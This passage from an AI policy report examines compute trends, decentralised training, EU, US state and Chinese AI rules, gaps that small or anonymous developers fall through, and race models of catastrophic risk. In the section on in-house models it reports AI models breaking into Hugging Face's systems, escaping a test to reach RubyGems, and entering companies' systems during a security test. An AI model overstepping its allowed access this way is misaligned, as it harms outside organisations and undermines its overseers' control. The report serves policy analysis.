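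Leading labs now keep more of their methods private, but staff who leave to found their own labs, as the founders of Anthropic and the neolabs did, take what they know with them. It is hard to say how much know-how spreads this way. The late dates forecast for the neolabs suggest that famous researchers are not enough without computing power. Barnett thinks the number of people who can meaningfully advance the frontier is still fairly small, which would help a government keep track of them, unless they moved to a country that refused to cooperate.

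### Falling compute needs

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls by a factor *r* each year, a 1,000-fold reduction takes log(1,000)/log(*r*) years. The table applies this formula to a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, when the largest training runs were around that size.

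| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²³ FLOP is enough | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | late 2031 |
| 10-fold | 3 years | mid-2028 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | early 2027 |

A run of 10²³ FLOP would occupy about 30 H100s instead of 30,000 for three months. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140,000 instead of $140 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, cheaper hardware would shorten the slowest case, measured in money, from 6.3 years to about five.

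The difference between two years and six is large for anyone planning a law, and researchers disagree partly because they count different things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a 3-fold yearly gain for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It also cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after this stage add another 3-fold gain. Counting both gives a 9-fold gain, so researchers can agree on the facts and still report different rates.

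Researchers also have to infer the saving in compute indirectly. They see that newer models score higher, and must work out how much extra compute the older methods would have needed to match them. This requires knowing how much extra compute improves ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated this from three families of models, each trained with one recipe at different sizes. The resulting estimates of the yearly saving ranged from nothing to 50-fold, depending on the family. Using only the most efficient models of their time gave a central estimate of about 9-fold, with a range from 3 to 40.

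The choice of models to compare can badly distort estimates of how quickly algorithms improve. Kimi K2.5 needed 86 times less compute than Grok 4, which came out about six months earlier. Taken as a trend, that would be a 7,000-fold fall each year, which is absurd. More likely, xAI used its compute wastefully, or Moonshot learned from other companies' models through distillation, which can be mistaken for an improvement in algorithms.

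The gain from better algorithms also depends on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount of compute, the gain over ten years may have been only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. A 2024 estimate for the whole field was 22,000-fold, or 2.7-fold a year. Some of the best methods help only in large training runs, so a small developer may gain less from them than a big one. Since two discoveries account for most of the measured progress, the yearly average is also a poor guide to the next two years, which might bring an advance comparable to the transformer or none at all.

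A 3-fold fall is a reasonable estimate for pre-training alone, and about 10-fold for all improvements together, though with a wide margin. A 60-fold fall cannot be ruled out. At any of these rates, training also gets cheaper for the leading labs, which have been increasing their compute about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Falling requirements therefore bring earlier capabilities within a small lab's budget, but they don't bring the lab to the frontier.

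### Training over the internet

A group without a data centre might still train a model by pooling chips in many places. The usual obstacle is communication, because in an ordinary training run thousands of chips exchange results after every small step, over cables far faster than any internet connection. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, then send the others only a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. The sites average these summaries, update their copies and continue training.

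By the summer of 2025 two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a 107-billion-parameter model trained over a one-gigabit network, about the speed of a good home connection. As of March 2026, the largest training run by a group of independent participants was *Covenant-72B* (2026), which produced a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its organisers compressed the updates more than 146-fold and let participants join and leave freely. The model performed competitively with models of similar scale trained in ordinary data centres.

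The rule of thumb above puts that run at 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion operations, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is a tenth of what the better Chinese open-weight models of last winter used, a twentieth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and at most a two-hundredth of the largest training runs. The method clearly works, but no group has used it near frontier scale. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, finds the results most promising for models of only a few billion parameters and notes that there is still no standard way to compare the method's costs with those of a data centre.

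Volunteers could in principle supply much more. Folding@home, a project that borrows idle computers for medical research, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak and passed 10¹⁸ operations a second. Without losses, a pool that powerful would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about two months to reach 5 × 10²⁴, enough for a model like last winter's Kimi K2.5. Real losses would be heavy, since home graphics cards have little memory and slow connections. A scattered group could therefore train a follower-class model sooner than one at 10²⁶ FLOP, but even that would take ten times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

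### What small developers still lack

Chips remain the hardest requirement to avoid. A few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, as Barnett notes, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026) says that the House Select Committee's separate report on how China acquires AI technology alleges sophisticated smuggling networks. Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips under American export controls. If these accusations are right, even the most successful followers still need good hardware, which a small lab is less likely to obtain.

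Developing a model costs more than the final training run. On Kumar and Manning's assumptions, most AI compute goes into experiments and serving customers. The $140,000 figure in the example above excludes salaries, data and the failed attempts from which somebody learned how to do the run. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. A three-person lab has no such support, which gives it a strong reason to start from weights that somebody else paid to train, as Anysphere did.

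Good training data is also expensive, as the reported $500 million a year in sales to Chinese labs suggests. Raw text from the web is plentiful, but skilled people have to write and check the worked examples that teach a model to program, use tools or carry out long tasks. Distillation is attractive partly because it produces such examples cheaply. Defences like Anthropic's make it more expensive, although developers can still query open-weight models as much as they like.

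Skilled people are scarce, but a developer needs fewer of them to adapt a model than to train one. Fine-tuning follows published recipes, whereas a large training run can fail in ways that only an experienced team will recognise. Barnett expects this shortage to matter much less if AI systems learn to do AI research themselves. A small group could then use a downloaded model to do some of the research it cannot hire people for, though it would still need chips to run the experiments.

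## Which developers do the rules cover, and which do they miss?

The European Union has the strictest rules now in force on capable AI models. California has a narrower law, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and China regulates AI services that the public can use. The United States has no federal law on frontier models, only voluntary commitments and pending bills. Most of the Western measures apply to developers based on the size of their training runs or their revenue. These criteria reliably cover the leading companies but miss almost everyone who starts from model weights that someone else trained.

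### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The category is wide, because training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much compute. Some models above the threshold are still excluded, such as one that can only transcribe speech, even if its training took ten times as much compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

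The duties apply to the "provider", the organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

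Providers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its total training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and hardware. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts because developers budget their compute in advance. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk.

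The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power matters for the Chinese followers because DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 all appear to fall below the threshold, so their developers did not have to notify anyone on grounds of compute. The Commission would have to notice such a model, assess it and issue a decision to bring it under the heavier rules, and new ones appear every few months.

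Developers who release a model as open source do not have to supply the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because the weights reveal little about the training data. Many open-weight models will not qualify for this exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so it can't ban commercial use or require very large users to obtain a separate licence. The developer also can't charge for access, or offer the model only on its own website with paid advertising. Models with systemic risk are not exempt.

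The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, and restrict or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. More than 30 providers received a request, so the office is already contacting more companies than the number with models near the frontier.

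The EU has few people to evaluate models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible has 36 staff. If Kumar and Manning are right that about 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, that would be four or five models for each member of staff. They warn that the legal workload could differ, because developers will never offer some of those models in Europe, while modified versions could add to the total.

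The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. None of the eight main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) alters the 10²⁵ presumption or the open-source exemption. The most important change for large labs is that the AI Office alone now oversees products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it has clearer powers to inspect premises. The amendments also postpone the rules for many "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

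### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a training-compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. When it releases a new model, it must publish a short report with basic facts such as the intended uses. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It also may not punish safety staff who report dangers.

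A frontier developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and release summaries of its risk assessments. It must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models. The law's civil penalties apply only to these large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

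SB 53 is more a disclosure law than a system of oversight. The attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but the law gives officials no power to test a model or order changes to it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million before the bill passed, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. In the law's opening findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and left those to future legislation. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions.

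Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it targets developers with more than $500 million in revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Illinois's AI safety law goes further in one respect by naming development itself as a trigger for regulation, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin when a company deploys a model.

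President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to stop states from regulating AI separately. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but overturning those laws would still take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets a developer report incidents under a federal scheme instead, if California has approved that scheme as equally strict.

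### China

China's rules for public AI services have no compute threshold. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the authorities can block foreign services that break the rules.

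A three-person company with a popular chatbot may have more duties under China's rules than a large laboratory that uses its model only internally. The rules also address political content at least as much as catastrophic risks. Still, Moonshot and Alibaba run public chatbots in China, so they answer to a regulator there even when American and European officials have little power over them.

### What companies have only promised

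Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Reuters names SpaceX, xAI's parent company). Mistral, Amazon and the Chinese labs trailing the leaders did not sign. The Accord is voluntary. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes it as four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the signatories have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

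Anthropic and OpenAI have also voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The evaluators at both companies may well see more than any regulator does, but they have no legal power to order a change.

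Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but those who decline must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that signing commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

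### Bills before Congress

Three proposals would replace some of these promises with federal law, though Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

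Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are all aimed at frontier AI. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

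Any of these would strengthen supervision of the companies that are already most visible. How Congress defined an advanced model and its developer would determine whether it also covered people who modify and redistribute models. A definition based on capability could include modified copies, while one based on who trained the model would mostly exclude the people who modify it.

### How a developer falls outside

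A developer can fall outside these rules because it uses too little compute, earns too little, qualifies for an exemption, works abroad, modifies a model instead of training one, keeps its model in-house, or hides who it is. Lawmakers left some of these gaps deliberately. California's legislators, for instance, wanted to avoid burdening small companies, although critics dispute whether such rules still favour incumbents.

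Because of the revenue test, a well-funded lab that sells nothing could build the most capable system in the world and have fewer duties than a company that sells a weaker one. If Safe Superintelligence, the neolab with no plans for early products, trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would count as a frontier developer under California's law. But without $500 million in revenue, it would not have to publish a safety framework or report on its internal use of the model, and without a release, it would not have to publish a transparency report. It would still have to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, but the law sets no civil penalty if it fails to report an incident.

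The AI Act does not specify when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider. The European Commission thinks this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A firm that exceeds the threshold generally has to document only its own changes, but if the original had systemic risk, the firm also takes on the heavier duties for systemic-risk models.

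Few modifications come close to the compute threshold, as the Commission acknowledges. For a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about the size of Kimi K2.5's training run, the threshold is roughly 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That much compute would cost about $2.3 million on H100s at $2 per chip-hour. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take far less compute, so the threshold can miss the modifications that matter most for safety.

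The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still treat a developer as a provider if its modification used less compute but sharply increased systemic risk. But the Commission's FAQ says that developers become providers "specifically" when they exceed one-third, and a firm that relied on this would have a reasonable complaint if it were later held to a stricter standard. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines also do not settle whether several small modifications by the same firm should be counted together.

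California's law counts compute more broadly but is no stricter towards firms that modify existing models. Its 10²⁶ total includes fine-tuning as well as the original training run. On the most natural reading, though, a frontier developer must itself have used that much compute, so a firm that downloads a very large model does not become one by modifying it.

**Keeping a model in-house.** The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping and not yet on the market. This exclusion mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI, in its own report, attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". Soares describes a similar case at Google, where a Gemini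 model entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. According to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

The Commission says a provider's duties last from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on this, because the Act is product legislation and a model still in testing may not yet be a product. Huxiu treats the exclusion as a structural gap. Andrš argues that purely internal models may still be covered. The Commission's guidelines give that view some support, because they count internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to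 others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products could plausibly meet that test. It is less clear whether a research model that escapes during an experiment would. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier incident, in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with the software repository RubyGems. In October it was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Those cases may show how much of a lab's work before release the Act covers.

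### Four developers, and what each would owe

Suppose a large American lab trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, earns $20 billion a year, and sells access in the United States and Europe but not in China. A Chinese lab trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, publishes the weights under a free licence, and runs a public chatbot at home. A 20-person startup in California downloads those weights, adapts them with 10²² FLOP (about $14,000 of computing), and sells the result as a coding assistant in the United States and Europe. An anonymous group trains a model over the internet with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as Covenant-72B took, and posts the weights under a pseudonym.

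| | Large US lab | Startup | Chinese lab | Anonymous group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All duties, including those for systemic risk | None for the model, some for the product | Copyright policy and training summary, unless the Commission designates the model | Same as the Chinese lab on paper, if its activity is commercial |
| California's SB 53 | All duties | Too little compute | Too little compute | Too little compute |
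| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Covered | Too little compute and revenue | Too little compute | Too little compute and revenue |
| China's Interim Measures | No public service in China | No public service in China | Security assessment and registration for the chatbot | No public service in China |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Only if it signs | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
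| Embedded evaluators (voluntary) | Only if it invites them | None | None | None |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI (not law) | Main target | Probably outside | Depends on final definitions, and hard to enforce | Nobody to enforce against |

The large lab is the only one of the four that faces demanding rules in both Europe and America. The EU could fine it up to $600 million, while California could seek at most $1 million per violation.

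The startup is exempt, but an official could easily find it because it has an office, a bank account and customers. It also has duties for its product, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI, which 高 lists among the EU rules that took effect in August 2026. If legislators decided that firms like this needed closer supervision, they could lower a threshold or rewrite the test for modifiers, and the startup would have to comply.

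The same amendment would do almost nothing about the anonymous group. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a jointly built model is usually whoever coordinates the work, and sometimes the collaboration itself. The website that hosts the weights is not the provider. If the coordinator is known only by a pseudonym, the AI Office has nobody to send a request to. The group might also have a legal defence, because the Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and volunteers who give a model away could argue that they aren't engaged in one. If California cut its threshold to 10²³ operations, the group would be in breach of the law but no easier to find.

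The Chinese lab is exempt from some of the AI Act's rules, and the others are hard to enforce against it. The Act applies wherever a provider is based, so the lab must publish its training summary if it wants to offer the model in Europe. The Commission could fine the lab or order it to withdraw the model. But the fine would be difficult to collect if the lab had no assets in Europe, and a withdrawal would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Chinese officials could enforce their own rules more easily because the lab is in China.

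If the lab's next model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the lab would lose the open-source exemption and have to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and appoint a European representative. It might decide that the European market didn't justify this work, release the weights elsewhere and clearly forbid their use in the EU. Under the guidelines, a company that built the model into a product and sold it in Europe anyway would then become the model's provider. If the startup upgraded to the new model without reading the licence, it would take on the full duties for a systemic-risk model, even though it has only 20 employees and could not have trained the model itself.

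## Does a larger number of developers make a disaster more likely?

Gaps in the rules matter more if every extra developer adds to the danger. Two arguments from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 suggest that extra developers usually do. One is about rivals who cut corners to finish first, and the other is about well-meaning people who each decide alone whether to do something risky. Both are short mathematical models, so readers can easily see which assumptions produce the danger and ask whether those assumptions fit AI labs.

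### A race to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

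Skimping on safety can change which team wins when μ is small, but it rarely does when μ is large, because the teams then differ so much in capability. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because the project succeeds with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success by *e*. The gain from cutting safety is therefore ε*se*/μ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway,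 which comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at *s* = μ/(*en*). Since *s* cannot exceed 1, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(*en*) when μ is less than *en*, and 0 otherwise.

With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero for two teams, 60 per cent for five and 98 per cent for a hundred. The risk rises because each extra team makes the others less likely to win, but doesn't reduce what they gain by cutting safety. One team among a hundred has only a 1 per cent chance of winning, so its carelessness will probably never matter, yet a small cut in safety improves its chances by as much as it would in a race between two.

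### When more teams make the race safer

The result changes if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1 (complete safety), so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. The most capable team always wins, so the danger depends on how far its capability falls below *en* − *e* + 1, the level at which a team takes full precautions.

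When *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, each of two competing teams takes full precautions only if its capability is at least 1.5. The better team falls short of this 14 per cent of the time, and its average risk is then 33 per cent, so the overall risk is 4.7 per cent. With five teams, competition raises the required capability to 3. The best team falls short more often, 24 per cent of the time, but usually not by much, because the best of five tends to be strong. Its average risk when it falls short is 17 per cent, so the overall risk drops to 4.0 per cent. With seven teams, the required capability reaches 4, the highest any team can have, so every team cuts safety and the overall risk rises to 12.5 per cent.

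| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 7 | 0% | 12.5% | 34% |
| 10 | 20% | 34% | 44% |
| 100 | 92% | 92% | 92% |

*Probability of disaster with e = 0.5 and μ = 4, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. More teams usually means a smaller lead, so the risk rises with every team added. AI labs probably fall between the last two columns, since they can test one another's released models but not the ones still in development. The exception might justify having three to five labs instead of two, but none of the columns supports having a hundred.

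### How well does the race fit AI labs?

The model draws every team's capability from the same range, so the hundredth team is as likely to win as any other. Real labs are not so evenly matched. Three companies lead, and FutureSearch's median forecasts for when the most prominent neolabs will reach the frontier range from 2031 to 2039. A startup that fine-tunes somebody else's model gives Anthropic or OpenAI no reason to hurry. So *n* should count only the labs with a realistic chance of finishing first, perhaps three today and at most a dozen or so. The 98 per cent figure therefore has little bearing on a world with thousands of small developers.

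The assumption of a single winner also looks too strong. Several companies sell similar models at a profit or hope to, and a lab that finishes three months behind the leader can still do well. A smaller prize for coming first has the same effect as lower enmity. With five teams that have no information and μ = 2, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. But the assumption also leaves out a risk, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in this model. If several labs each end up with a dangerous system, each system adds to the risk.

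According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a disaster also leaves every team with nothing, whoever caused it. That may be true of an AI that escapes all human control, but a smaller accident might ruin only the company responsible. Rivals would then have less reason to take risks just to keep that company from winning.

Precautions do not always slow a lab down either. Businesses do not want an agent that deletes their files, so work on reliability can pay for itself, and a lab would do it however many rivals it had. The theoretical model applies well to precautions that do delay a release, such as holding back a finished AI system for three months of testing.

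The model also has no regulator. If a regulator required a safety level of at least 0.9 from every team, the risk could never exceed 10 per cent, however many teams there were. But if the rule did not cover one serious contender, that team could gain up to 0.9 on every other team by dropping its precautions, a large advantage when capabilities range only from 0 to 2. A gap in the rules is therefore most dangerous when it leaves out a lab near the frontier. An exemption for small companies does little harm in this respect if it covers only labs with no hope of winning.

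*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) models a different kind of contest, in which two competitors are enough to create the danger but each additional one makes the players less reckless. All the players end up equally reckless, and the player most inclined to recklessness alone determines which levels of recklessness can last. If this model is closer to the truth, who joins the race matters more than how many do.

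### Models from 2026

Polborn has since co-written a paper with the opposite result about the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

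When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing to build AGI even though each expects to lose from its arrival. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could be why some executives warn that AI might kill everyone while spending billions to build it. Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI forward. With few firms, this can also make AGI safer, because each firm can devote more resources to safety, but above the critical number it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

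Gan's paper on the race, which also covers the White House Accord, gives a similar account with numbers. In it, labs use 5 per cent of their compute for safety research and divide the rest between serving customers and making their models more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, while a lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

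In this model, a lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the danger by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. This threshold rises with the number of labs because each lab counts only 1/*N* of the danger that its own speed creates, and because it has *N* − 1 rivals to take the prize from. On Gan's figures, the threshold is 5.0 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. The probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. It stops rising at four because the labs are by then putting all the compute not reserved for safety into research.

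Only the differences between these probabilities are informative. Gan took the starting figure of 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. The model also cannot reproduce the race it describes if the starting figure is below about 12 per cent, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The right starting figure should be higher than those medians, because the surveys do not assume a race at full speed. The calculations cover at most five labs, each with its own supply of compute, so they are not evidence about hundreds of small ones.

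Coordination affects the risk much more than the number of labs does. With three labs racing, the probability of disaster is 75 per cent. It falls to 53 per cent if one lab disappears and the other two keep racing, and to 6 per cent if all three adopt a common limit on the share of compute that goes into research. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the probability falls to 57 per cent.

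Gan also finds that openness could slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common limit. Closed labs have more to gain from hurrying. Gan acknowledges that real openness falls well short of this, because releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Still, in the model, more sharing between labs can slow the race even though more labs speed it up, and people often confuse these two effects.

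### When would two firms pause?

Developers might also restrain themselves without any rule. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each set their speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

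Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing as a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a pause, because each would do better by racing whatever the other did. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, the firms won't race forever, because each would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival did not. Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so two firms facing a hazard of 0.9 might both pause or both race, and both would prefer the pause.

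Firms therefore find it easier to hold back when the danger is great, provided that they recognise it. If the hazard is 0.9 but they think it is 0.4, they will race. Secrecy can also undermine a pause, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while may build a lead before the other notices. For part of the range in which a pause is possible, the pause lasts only if firms detect each other's advances soon enough. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data is useful partly because outside evaluators could shorten the delay in detection if they were free to report what they saw.

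The model has only two firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats the race as one between the United States and China, also concedes that private companies and smaller states may be racing. Each additional contender gives the others one more rival whose hidden progress they must watch. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a leader that pauses lets its rival catch up, giving up its lead in return for safety. A leader may be willing to do this if its only rival will then pause too, but it has much less reason to if a third or fourth firm will overtake them both.

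### Do people behave this way?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people through two-player races. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units. But a winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

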